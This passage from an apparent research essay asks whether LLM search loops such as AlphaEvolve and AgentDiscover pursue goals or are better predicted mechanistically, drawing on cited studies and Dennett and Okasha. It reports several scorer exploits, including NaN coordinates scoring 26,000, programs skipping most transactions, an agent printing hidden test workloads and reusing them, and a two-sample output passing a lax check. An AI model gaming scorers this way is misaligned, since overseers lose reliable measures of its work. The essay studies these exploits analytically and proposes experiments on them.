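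The change also had a clear benefit under the loop's score, which depended on the worst of several weighted error rates, including the rate of missed attacks in long prompts. In the researchers' final tests, the plain attention probe missed 88% of such attacks, while a MultiMax probe missed 0.4%, though it raised more false alarms. A goal forecaster who understood this weakness could have predicted a move away from averaging, but so could a mechanistic forecaster who had seen the proposer replace averages with maxima in a sample of edits. The human researchers arrived at the same design, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because they too had read the earlier work.

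### How much does a rediscovery count?

We can measure the evidence from a rediscovery with a likelihood ratio,

P(rediscovery | goal description) / P(rediscovery | mechanistic account)

A ratio of 1 means the rediscovery favours neither account. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal forecaster gives a well-known, high-scoring trick a 95% chance of appearing and the mechanistic forecaster gives it 90%. If the trick appears, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Its natural logarithm, 0.054, is the difference between their logarithmic scores. Ten independent rediscoveries like this would give a combined ratio of only about 1.7.

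If the trick does not appear, the ratio is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. With these illustrative figures, it would take 13 rediscoveries to offset one miss. The misses in the table above are therefore more informative than a long list of successes. Rediscoveries by the same proposer are also not independent, because one fact about its training data could explain many of them.

This is why it matters whether researchers publish their failures. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, complained that DeepMind had initially described only the 13 mathematical problems, out of more than 50, on which AlphaEvolve improved on the known result. Davis also asked how much human time and how many settings each result had required. Georgiev and colleagues later included their failures and reported that experts who gave advice got much better results than non-experts.

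A trick that scores well but is rare in the training data would be a more informative test. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the goal forecaster gives the loop an 80% chance of finding it and the mechanistic forecaster gives 10%. Finding the trick would then favour the goal description by 8 to 1, and missing it would favour the mechanistic account by 4.5 to 1.

### Tests that separate recall from convergence

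The most direct test would use a problem where a popular trick scores lower than one the proposer can't have read about. Researchers would have to invent the better trick, keep it unpublished, and check that the proposer could write it. They would also measure how often the proposer writes each trick when scores play no part. With a modest search budget, the goal description predicts that the loop will settle on the better trick, while the mechanistic account predicts that it will settle on the popular one.

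The Hardy–Littlewood problem comes fairly close to this test, although its better constructions were already in print. Evenly spaced intervals give a value approaching 1.5, which mathematicians once believed was the best possible. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for a general formula, AlphaEvolve quickly found this simple construction and made no further progress without hints. That fits the mechanistic account, but in search mode the loop got slightly past 1.5. Nobody measured how often the proposer would have written either construction.

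Researchers could also run the same loop with two versions of a model, one trained before a trick was published and one trained after. If the trick appears much more often with the newer version, the proposer is probably reproducing it from its training data. The newer model may also be better at programming, so the comparison needs control tricks that are in both versions' training data. No published study of search loops appears to have made this comparison. AlphaEvolve found the MultiMax design before the paper that introduced it came out, so rerunning that search with a newer proposer would complete the comparison.

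Disguising the problem is easier, and Georgiev and colleagues did this three times. In one experiment, they asked AlphaEvolve for a function to maximise a hidden score and revealed only that the score was related to number theory. The underlying problem was to prove a lower bound on how common prime numbers are. Good solutions use the Möbius function, which assigns 1, −1 or 0 to each whole number according to its prime factors. AlphaEvolve's programs soon used it too, but reached only 0.938, below the known bound of about 0.993. The disguise was weak, since the Möbius function is so famous that the words "number theory" may have been enough to suggest it.

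Another disguised problem was to find how far a stack of blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The prompt showed the scorer's code without mentioning blocks. Within two iterations, AlphaEvolve found the right form of the solution and, in its written reasoning, derived a rule from the constraints in the code. In the next iteration it expressed the rule with harmonic numbers, the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on that appear in the textbook answer. This looks more like working out the answer than remembering it, but a model can recall an answer without showing that in its written reasoning.

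The third experiment gives the best evidence for convergence. It sought the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of connections, but the researchers prompted the model only for 100 lists of real numbers. After they repaired a flaw in the scorer, the loop's results approached the known optimal curve. The model had little from which to recognise the problem, so the improvement probably came mostly from scoring and selection.

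None of the three experiments also ran its problem in plain wording with the same scorer and budget, so we can't tell how much recall would have helped.

Experiments with distant seeds need a similar control. A stronger version of the RankEvolve experiment would combine several unrelated seeds with several proposers, including one that makes random edits. It could also test conditions in which a known trick lowers the score. For example, researchers could build document collections in which words with the same first five letters have unrelated meanings. If the final programs still shortened words, the proposer's habits would predict the result better than the score would.

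These tests separate recall from convergence, but convergence alone doesn't refute the mechanistic account, which includes selection as well as the proposer's habits. A loop can improve a list of numbers step by step without remembering or wanting the answer. The goal description would gain support if very different proposers reliably reached the same trick on the same budget. A forecaster could then predict the result from the scorer alone, without sampling any of the proposers. If this forecast were as accurate as the mechanistic one, it would be preferable because it needs less information.

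### Do new results favour the goal description?

A loop can't recall a finished result that nobody had found before. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. On another problem, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and they asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs. It didn't rule out some of them, and the researchers then realised that they had overlooked the effect of a condition in the problem. They conjectured two inequalities as a result, and another mathematician later proved both.

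These cases rule out simple copying, but they are still consistent with a wide search through familiar methods. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve is best at results already within reach of current mathematics, where the difficulty is finding the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a three-dimensional grid with no five on the same sphere or plane. AlphaEvolve raised the record for a 10 × 10 × 10 grid from 27 points to 28, and the researchers attribute the gain to its trying thousands of unusual search methods until one worked. AlphaEvolve also set a record by finding 112 points in a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, but the researchers had told it that the best arrangement was probably nearly symmetrical, with most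 points near the edge.

A new result would favour the goal description if the loop reached it through an idea that the proposer rarely writes, and did so much sooner than the proposer's propensity to write that idea and the budget would suggest. Judging this requires knowing what the same computing time would have achieved without the loop. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) provides part of that comparison. Its loop, with Claude Fable 5.1 as the proposer, set ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $27.72. But the seed program had already beaten all ten old records before the model proposed anything. The next 14 iterations raised the total score across these ten packings and two smaller ones by about 1%.

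Sander describes several of the model's ideas as genuine algorithmic innovations. One is basin hopping, which repeatedly disturbs a good packing and improves it again. But the same paper lists basin hopping among the methods of the best existing solvers. The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, although adding one tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. The old records for 103, 105 and 106 circles were below 5.164 too. A forecaster who knew nothing about the loop could have seen from the old records that better packings existed for these four numbers of circles.

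## Which features of the search does the goal description miss?

A forecaster could predict more about a run than its final score, including how often the loop improves on its best program, how much each edit changes, when progress stops, and how much better the loop does than a model that writes many separate programs. Two runs can end with the same score and differ in all of these.

### How 15 models searched

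*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models in the same loop on eight tasks. Two tasks were to find a short route through 30 or 60 cities, and two were to write prompts for summarising or simplifying text. The others were to find equations for the motion of two oscillators and to write rules for packing two sets of items into bins. On each task, every model had the same initial candidates, scorer and selection rule, and up to ten proposals in each of 30 generations. Each model ran twice on each task. The prompts showed the models earlier candidates with their scores and asked for a better one, so the supposed desire was the same for all 15 models, whether a forecaster infers it from the scorer or from the prompt.

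On a common scale from 0 to 100, the average gain between the first and last generations ranged from about 14 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 31 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation with 56.9 but finished at 75.3, behind Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which rose from 51.0 to the highest final score, 81.6.

Zhang and his co-workers looked for measures that correlated with a high final score. In the table, an effect of 0.32 for a measure means that a model one standard deviation above average on it had a final score 0.32 standard deviations above average.

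| Measure | Effect on final score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the candidates over the whole run | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Novelty in the first generation | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Best of 12 attempts without feedback | 0.32 | 10.3% |
| Share of generations that set a new best score | 0.45 | 19.8% |
| Share of edits that beat their parents | 0.53 | 36.7%, together with the score without feedback and the size of the edits |

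Novelty, measured as the distance to the most similar earlier candidate, did not predict the final score. Models that made larger edits tended to finish lower, but this effect almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often an edited candidate scored higher than its parent. Large edits therefore seem to lower final scores mainly because they are less likely to be improvements. Zhang and colleagues describe the strong models as local refiners, which make frequent small gains in an ever narrower region, and the weak ones as drifting. On the 60-city route, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B did about equally well without feedback. Gemini's later routes then grew more alike, while Mistral kept switching between very different ones.

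The two strongest measures come from the run itself, which limits their use in a forecast. When all models start from the same candidates, a run that keeps setting new bests will tend to finish higher. In an experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers replaced some of a strong refiner's proposals with those of a weaker refiner that did about as well without feedback. On the 60-city route and one of the bin-packing tasks, the final score fell steadily as the weaker model's share grew. The effect on summarising prompts was smaller and less consistent. However, the researchers acknowledge that the two models may also differ in other habits. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences among current models may be larger or smaller.

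None of these forecasts follows from "It wants a high score" alone. A forecaster could argue that a loop with this aim would make small changes to its best candidates, because good solutions often lie close together, or that it would search widely to avoid missing a better region. Both strategies are rational in some circumstances. In the study, novelty made a new best more likely when a generation's candidates were close together, but slightly less likely when they were spread more widely than usual. Even a forecaster who correctly chose local refinement would have predicted it for all 15 models, but the main finding is that some of them drifted.

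### Recycled code and long plateaus

Records of edits show other patterns that would be hard to predict from the goal. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four loops, including OpenEvolve, on mathematical and competitive programming tasks. Each run had 100 iterations, but the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the seed. It typically appeared about halfway through a programming run and about three quarters of the way through a mathematical one.

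About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five iterations before. In 118 of the 121 runs, this share grew as the run went on. Some of the repetition may be sensible, since restoring a line can undo a bad edit, and some lines are so common that many programs need them. But someone who knew only that the loop "wants" a high score couldn't have predicted whether the share would be 30% or 3%. A likely mechanistic explanation is that the model has no memory of earlier calls, so it has no record of the deleted lines unless the prompt lists them. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest adding this history to the prompt, which would test the explanation.

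The models also changed numerical settings more often than they made any other kind of edit, although the odds of a gain were about 1.6 times as high for edits that made a program more efficient or changed its structure. A forecaster who expected the loop to try whatever was most likely to raise the score would have predicted a different mix of edits. This evidence isn't decisive, because most edits were of several kinds at once, and changes to settings were also unusually common among the ancestors of the best programs.

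Much of the late progress on the mathematical tasks did not require a language model. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimiser to adjust their numerical settings, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the result matched or beat the run's final score.

When the prompts behind 36 improvements were rerun ten times each, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Given a prompt, a forecaster can therefore predict the resulting program's approximate score much better than its exact code.

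### Loops against repeated sampling

A loop's score can rise because each proposal is another chance to get a good program, and because later proposals can build on earlier ones. In repeated sampling, the model writes every program from the task description alone and the researchers keep the best, so only the first reason applies. Someone who knows only that a system wants a high score can't tell whether the loop or repeated sampling will do better.

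AlphaEvolve's developers tested the system with a fixed seed, which made results much worse, and also removed other parts one by one, with three runs per setting and the same compute budget. Leaving background information out of the prompt made results worse on both matrix multiplication and sphere packing. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when they used only a small model, let the loop edit only one function instead of the whole file, or stopped it from evolving its own prompt instructions. A goal forecaster could have predicted that background information would help, because a rational agent does better with more knowledge. But the goal was the same in every version, so the forecaster could not have used it to predict how large any of these effects would be.

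*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that building on earlier programs helped much less on most of its tasks. It analysed 600 runs of three loops (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) with gpt-5-mini as the proposer. Each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gives the loop about six times as many tokens. The table shows how much higher the loops scored when both methods had the same number of tokens. It includes smaller comparisons with two other models.

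| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle) | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| CloudCast (cheap data transfer between cloud providers) | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM (sharing hardware among language models) | 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

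With gpt-5-mini, the loops scored 7% higher on average than repeated sampling, so more attempts alone reached about 93% of the loops' score. The rest came from building on selected programs. With Gemini, the loops' average advantage was 30%, so repeated sampling reached only about 77% of their score. The split between selection and more attempts therefore depends on both the task and the proposer, and a forecaster can't work it out from the scorer alone.

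These percentages can understate the loop's contribution. On the 26 circles, a plain grid with one extra circle scores 2.54, and AlphaEvolve's 2.635 is only about 4% higher. The loops' scores were also still rising when the comparison ended, while repeated sampling had nearly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap.

How the loop compares with repeated sampling depends heavily on the task. Suppose a good program needs several specific changes, each with a 10% chance of appearing in any one proposal or independent sample. If each change raises the score and the loop always builds on its best program, it needs about ten proposals per change. An independent sample has to contain all the changes at once, which takes about 100 samples for two changes and 1,000 for three. If a proposal uses six times the resources of a sample, the loop uses the equivalent of 120 samples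 for two changes and 180 for three. Repeated sampling therefore uses slightly fewer resources for two changes but more than five times as many for three. This may be why AlphaEvolve gained so much on matrix multiplication, where one set of improvements took 15 edits.

Exploits can also distort such comparisons. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve at first appeared to score five times as high as repeated sampling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues excluded programs that skipped transactions, the advantage shrank to 2%. A goal forecaster who knew that skipping transactions could raise the score would have expected every run to do it. But only three of the 120 gpt-5-mini runs on this task ended with a best program that skipped transactions, and none of the 118 best programs the researchers checked from the Gemini runs did.

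*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested how much the choice of programs in the prompt matters. The loop performed about as well as normal when the prompt contained the best earlier programs without their scores, but performance collapsed when it contained randomly chosen programs with their scores. The model needed good programs to build on, but it didn't need their scores.

Separate runs are another way to make more attempts. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues found that the best of 40 EvoX runs on the Heilbronn problem scored 19% higher than an average single run, while on circle packing the difference was less than 1%. On PRISM, the best way to divide about 800 proposals among runs depended on the system. EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22.

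### The first candidates

The order in which a loop uses its token budget also matters. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 12 simple loops with a version of repeated sampling in which the model edits the same seed every time. With equal numbers of tokens, this baseline beat some but not all of the loops, and the best loop differed between tasks and models.

As the loops ran, their programs became more alike. The researchers tried to prevent this by rejecting candidates too similar to earlier ones, but more variety did not reliably raise the score. On circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without this rule and between 2.04 and 2.34 with different versions of it, although these averages are quite uncertain. Runs that ended well had often become repetitive too, but their programs were variations on a good design.

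The median score of the first 15 candidates was a better guide to the final result. A good start might only indicate that the loop suits the task, so the researchers tested whether improving the start would improve the result. They used the first part of the budget for repeated edits of the seed, then started the loop from the best of these. On average, this did better than using the whole budget for either method alone. When they started OpenEvolve and two other established loops from the best program found in such a first stage, final scores rose by 2% to 21% without increasing the total budget.

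Without the extra stage, none of the three established loops explored their options well enough before committing to one. A goal forecaster could argue that a rational agent would look at many options first, but the loops were already described as wanting a high score before the stage was added.

### Lucky scores and a "crazy" prompt

Some of a loop's apparent progress can be luck. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, a design's score varied between attempts because each probe's training started from random numbers. They believe the large early improvement in the run came partly from "climbing randomness", meaning the loop kept designs that had been lucky. The gains on their final tests were smaller than expected from the scores during the run, but still substantial. The weighted error fell from 3.53% for the plain attention probe to 2.53% for the late design.

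This effect grows with the noise in the scores and the number of candidates. Suppose 2,500 designs were all equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score would still be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. If the scorer trained four copies of each probe and averaged their results, both the noise and this false gain would fall by half. Kramár and his co-workers trained several copies of each probe to reduce the noise this way.

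A goal forecaster can say that the loop wants a high recorded score, whether or not luck produced that score, but can't estimate from this how much of the recorded improvement will disappear in a new test. That estimate requires knowing the amount of noise in the scores and the number of candidates, which are details of the mechanism.

Late in the same run, the best programs began to include strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Comments have no effect when a program runs, so they could not have raised the score directly. The researchers think their prompt for a "crazy idea" probably caused them. The loop may have amplified the effect, because when a program with such comments became a parent, it would have appeared in later prompts. A forecaster could have expected some odd language after reading the prompt, but not from knowing the scorer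 alone.

### How much does each forecaster need to know?

These gaps matter less if people use the goal description only to make rough forecasts from little information, as the human could and Dennett's Martian could not. Someone who knows only the scorer can predict that a loop will probably improve on its seed program, whichever model it uses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all 15 models had a higher average score in the last generation than in the first.

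More specific forecasts require more information from both forecasters.

| Forecast | What the goal forecaster needs | What the mechanistic forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| The loop will improve on its seed | The scorer, and whether the model is capable of better programs | The selection rule, and how often the model's edits improve the seed |
| One model will finish ahead of another | A measure of each model's ability to improve programs | Sample edits from each model |
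| The loop will beat repeated sampling | Whether edits of good programs keep raising the score, and what each method costs | The same |
| Progress will stop halfway through | How soon the model will run out of improvements | Trial runs, or records of similar runs |
| The programs will contain odd comments | The prompt | The prompt |

In the first row, the goal forecaster needs meaningfully fewer facts than the mechanistic forecaster. In the other rows, both need much the same facts about the proposer, the prompt and the costs.

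The mechanistic forecaster's information can take many tokens to collect. If 20% of a model's edits beat their parents, a sample of 100 edits would usually give an estimate within about eight percentage points of that figure. With OpenEvolve and gpt-5-mini, those edits would use about 2.3 million tokens, half as many as a full run of 200 iterations. That is a lot for predicting one run, but it is only about 1% of the tokens used by 40 runs. The estimate would also be too high for the later part of a run, since improvements become rarer as the programs get better.

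A forecaster can also use records of other loops, which takes less work than sampling the model. Someone who has read the results of Pelleriti and colleagues could predict that the best program in a new run of 100 iterations will be only a few edits from the seed and that many added lines will be copies of deleted ones. These patterns held across four loops and five models, though nobody has yet used them to make recorded forecasts for new runs.

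## If something wants a high score, which part of the system is it?

A loop contains a language model, a growing collection of programs and a selection rule, and people set it all up. The forecasts so far have treated the loop as one thing that either does or doesn't want a high score, but at least four things could have that desire, and a forecaster would expect different behaviour depending on which one does. For circle packing, the candidates are as follows.

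| Candidate | Belief | Desire | Action | What the ascription predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer during one call | What the prompt and its training tell it about the problem | Whatever the prompt asks for | Writing one edit | Even the first edits look like attempts to raise the score |
| The evolved program | The best packing it has found so far | A larger sum of radii | Moving and enlarging circles | It improves packings from many different starting positions |
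| The whole loop over many cycles | The archive | A higher best score | Choosing parents and storing programs | High-scoring kinds of program become more common |
| The people who wrote the scorer | The score measures what they care about | A useful packing | Writing and repairing the scorer | They reject an exploit once they notice it |

The people's desire differs from the others. A packing that scores 26,000 points because its coordinates are "not a number" satisfies the loop's supposed desire for a high score but is useless to the people. A forecaster who assumed that the loop shared its designers' desire would therefore expect no exploits.

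Saying that the evolved program wants a high score is useful only in some cases. A program that returns 26 fixed positions does the same thing every time, so we can predict its output without mentioning a goal. For a program in AlphaEvolve's search mode, knowing the goal helps us predict what it will do with a packing it hasn't been given before.

The proposer's supposed desire for a high score depends mostly on its prompt. AlphaEvolve's sample prompt includes a request for an improvement, but FunSearch's model receives little more than a pattern to continue. A simple proposer also keeps no memory between calls, so if it wants a high score in two separate calls, that is because the software sent it similar prompts both times.

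### Natural selection as a precedent

Philosophers of biology have long argued over a similar question, because natural selection also produces things that look designed. In one of Dennett's examples, a ground-nesting bird pretends to have a broken wing, which lures predators away from its chicks. There is a good reason for this behaviour, but the bird doesn't understand it. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) quotes a 1983 passage in which Dennett asks who recognised the reason and answers, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

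*Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) says that Dennett considers the intentional stance more basic than the design stance, and disagrees with him. On his view, we find purposes in nature by interpreting it, and we always have some freedom in how we interpret it. A search loop leaves us less freedom, because somebody wrote down its scorer.

Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agents in evolution. They may treat an organism as an agent, for example by saying that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, or they may treat natural selection as an agent that chooses the spines. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds the first way well grounded and thinks the second often leads to confusion. In a search loop, the evolved program corresponds to the organism and the loop to natural selection, so "the loop wants a high score" is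 the kind of statement Okasha distrusts.

One of Okasha's reasons is that no theory guarantees that natural selection maximises fitness, so biologists need evidence in each case that a trait is a good adaptation. The same reason applies to search loops, which aren't guaranteed to maximise the score either. In the example of the two loopholes, the loop usually ended with the lower-scoring one when the budget was small.

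Okasha also argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. Evolved programs meet this condition imperfectly. For example, AlphaEvolve's late probe designs contain strange, useless comments. Wilson objects that, read strictly, the condition would exclude most organisms too, since some genes spread at the expense of the organism that carries them. He suggests that unity of purpose comes in degrees, in which case a few useless comments don't matter much.

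Von Bülow objects to treating selection as an agent for a different reason, which is that its "beliefs" explain nothing. Suppose we say that natural selection "believes" good eyesight helps animals survive. This belief could be false only through luck, for instance if lightning killed the animals with the best eyes, and such luck evens out over many generations. We never need to say that selection favoured a trait because it mistakenly thought the trait was useful. Von Bülow proposes a simpler "selection stance", which assumes only that a process keeps filtering for some quality and makes progress in the long run. He applies it to genetic algorithms as well as to living things.

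Using the selection stance, we can predict everything in the table's row for the whole loop without mentioning beliefs or desires. But the argument about error is weaker for search loops, which don't have millions of years for luck to even out. When AlphaEvolve kept probe designs that had scored well by chance, the inflated scores could influence many later prompts. One could call this a false belief, but we would make the same predictions by saying that the archive contains some lucky scores.

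A more serious limit of the comparison with biology is that a language model's edits may already be biased towards higher scores before selection. Von Bülow points out that mutations are undirected, so even the worst options have to be tried. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a great deal of human code, and its prompt often includes the goal.

Gardner (2019), who also discusses Okasha's book, would rather judge the concept of an agent by whether it helps scientists form testable hypotheses than by its philosophical tidiness. By that standard, asking which part of a loop wants a high score is worthwhile only if the possible answers lead to different predictions about the results of an experiment.

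### Instruction or selection?

The main difficulty is that most prompts instruct the proposer to raise the same score that the selection rule rewards. An exploit may therefore appear because the proposer followed its instructions, because selection kept a lucky accident, or both. Most exploits come with no clue to the cause, but a few do. In the puzzle with the three guards, the proposer wrote that it would attack the simulation, which looks like an attempt to score well by any means. In the search for cache policies, the exploit was probably a careless deletion that selection then kept.

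Researchers could separate the effects of the prompt and parent selection by varying the two independently. In half of the runs, the prompt would include the scores and a request for a higher one, and in the other half it would include only a request for another valid version of the program. Within each half, the loop would choose parents by score in some runs and at random in the others. The scorer would grade every program in all four conditions, even where the grade was not used.

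The next table shows what three explanations predict for the average share of programs that contain an exploit after 1,000 proposals. The numbers are illustrative and assume that a child keeps its parent's exploit 90% of the time, that selection by score always picks the best program, and that random selection draws from all earlier programs equally.

| Explanation | Score shown, parents chosen by score | Score shown, random parents | Score hidden, parents chosen by score | Score hidden, random parents |
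|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction produces exploits (2% of edits to honest programs if the score is shown, none if hidden) | 86% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploits are accidents that selection spreads (0.1% of such edits in both cases) | 33% | 0.5% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Both (2% if shown, 0.1% if hidden) | 86% | 9% | 33% | 0.5% |

Selection spreads whatever the proposer has written, so it matters even when only the instruction produces exploits. We can therefore learn about the proposer by comparing how often new exploits appear when the score is shown and when it is hidden. If hiding the score makes them much rarer, knowing what the proposer was asked to do helps predict its edits, which supports ascribing the goal to it. Ascribing the goal to the proposer doesn't help predict its edits if hiding the score makes no difference.

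Counting new exploits separately from inherited ones would help. In this simple model, the chance that a run contains at least one exploit is the same whether parents are chosen by score or at random, because selection can't favour an exploit before one exists. That chance is 63% if new exploits appear in 0.1% of edits and almost 100% if they appear in 2%.

In the condition that hides the scores, the order of the programs may still suggest what counts as better, because FunSearch's prompt puts the lower-scoring program first. Scores can also work as information rather than as a goal, since the proposer can infer from a score of 26,000 that the program contains something unusual. A further condition could show the scores but ask for something unrelated, such as shorter code.

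*DeltaEvolve* ran an experiment close to part of this design and found that the proposer needed good programs in its prompt but not their scores. The experiment measured ordinary performance, though, and changing the prompt may affect exploits differently.

### Changing the goal during a run

A third test would change the scorer halfway through. Suppose a circle-packing loop has spent 500 proposals increasing the sum of the radii. The researchers then switch the score to the radius of the smallest circle and rescore the whole archive. If they tell the proposer about the change, its next edits should be different. If they don't, it should keep editing any given program as before, and the loop should change only gradually as other programs become parents. A program that returns fixed positions will keep returning them, while one that searches for positions when it runs will adapt immediately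 if it receives the new scoring function.

In the most informative version, the prompt would still ask for a large sum, but selection would reward making the smallest circle large. If the proposer pursues what it was asked for, its new edits should favour the sum, but if selection is strong enough, the surviving programs should still favour a larger smallest circle.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops this kind of intervention into a general test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the wrong direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore finds the cheese in 70% of attempts if it tries to go right (0.75 × 0.9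 + 0.25 × 0.1) and in 30% if it tries to go left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three quarters of the time, these figures are reversed, and a mouse that has had time to learn will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe got wider.

Two further checks identify what the agent wants. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The mouse should also stop responding to changes in the cheese's location if its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

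In a search loop, the action is the program and the outcome is its score. The whole loop passes the test, because a new scorer leads to different surviving programs. It also passes the last check, because if every program received the same score whatever it did, changing that score wouldn't affect which programs became parents. However, a loop with random edits would pass for the same reasons. The mechanistic account already predicts this adaptation from the selection rule, so passing the test doesn't make the goal description a better predictor.

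Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat fails the test because it would behave the same if someone turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers passes, since the designers would have built it differently. A policy learned by reinforcement learning usually fails once training has stopped, but the training process passes. A proposer with fixed weights and an unchanged prompt is like the trained policy. An evolved program that returns fixed positions resembles the thermostat.

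But a language model is a less clear case because it can read. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when told that their actions will have different consequences. A proposer may also adapt when its prompt describes a new scorer. To check whether it is responding to consequences or just to the description, researchers could add to the prompt that nobody will run or score the next program. A proposer that still tailored its program to the new scorer would fail the check that the mouse passes.

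The answer also depends on how finely we divide the system. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a learning system made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward each action will bring. In a detailed model these are two agents, since the actor seeks high estimates and the critic seeks accurate ones. In a model that leaves out the estimates, they are a single agent that seeks reward. A proposer and its selection rule could likewise count as one agent or as separate parts.

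Their method also wrongly assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot assistant to one agent when the two share a goal. It could likewise merge a proposer with the rest of the loop if the proposer is told to raise the score that selection rewards, which is another reason to test the two with conflicting goals. The proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that they always choose optimally, and a loop with a limited budget often doesn't.

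### When the proposer directs the search

The more decisions the proposer makes, the stronger the case for ascribing the goal to it. The coding agents in Vesper, which exploited the circle-packing scorer, could read files and test their programs, but software chose the parent program before each agent started. The agent in *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) instead searches a database of earlier programs and ideas, decides what to build on, runs its own experiments, and chooses when to abandon an approach. Software still scores the programs and shows the agent how far it is from the target.

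On a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, AgentDiscover's best program took 960 cycles after $100 of model use. OpenEvolve's took 1,174, and the best from the other three systems took 1,098. All the systems used Claude Opus 5 and the same scorer, so a forecaster who knew only the model and the goal could not have predicted the difference. Each result comes from a single run.

The words "belief" and "action" have more to refer to in AgentDiscover than in a simple loop. Before each submission, the agent must predict the score in writing. The prediction can be wrong, and a forecaster can check whether the agent drops an idea after a disappointing result. The agent's actions include database searches and experiments that earn no points themselves but may help it earn points later.

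AgentDiscover is also harder to forecast mechanistically. OpenEvolve's selection rule is public, so a forecaster can simulate it, but AgentDiscover has no fixed rule for choosing what to build on. Dennett's condition for using the intentional stance, that predicting a system from its design is impractical, therefore fits AgentDiscover much better than it fits a short controller. We don't yet know whether the stance predicts AgentDiscover's behaviour well, because Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which search strategies their agents use.

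The paper reports one exploit that looks more like planning than anything selection alone would produce. The task was to distribute work evenly, and the scorer tested each program on recorded workloads that the agent was not supposed to see. Some programs printed the data they received, and the system returned this output to the agent as feedback. Later programs contained answers worked out from the data, and the best score rose from 0.153 to 0.201. Printing the data earned no points, so selection by score would not have favored it. An agent that wanted a higher score would have had a reason to print it, because the output was useful later. But programmers often print data to check their code, and the paper doesn't establish why the first programs did so.

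On another task, a scorer for cleaning up noisy signals did not check the length of the output. A program that returned only two samples earned 0.9259, exactly the score recorded for AgentDiscover. Four other systems using the same model scored between 0.64 and 0.82. One of them, CORAL, also lets agents direct the search, so giving agents that control does not always produce this exploit.

The instructions remain a confound. AgentDiscover's prompt includes a target, a statement that beating it is the purpose of the run, and an instruction to change ideas if progress levels off. When the agent changes its idea, it may be pursuing a high score flexibly or following that instruction.

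The agent also does not stay the same for the whole run. When it stalls or its record of the session becomes too long to reread efficiently, it writes down a lesson and stops. A new session starts with the same database and files but none of the earlier reasoning. It makes sense to attribute the plans within a session to the agent, but a goal that lasts for the whole run also depends on the software that keeps the database and gives every new session the same target.

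In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) left out selection by score entirely. They asked nine language models to improve a harness, the software that gives another model its tools and instructions. Each model had up to 20 rounds to edit the harness, test it on 160 tasks and study the failures. They then tested each model's last version on 448 new tasks, even if an earlier version had done better on the first 160.

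All nine models improved on the starting harness, which scored 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 45.8. No software kept the best version for them, so the improvement had to come from the models' edits and their decisions about what to keep. This makes the proposer a much better candidate for the part that wants a high score than it is in FunSearch.

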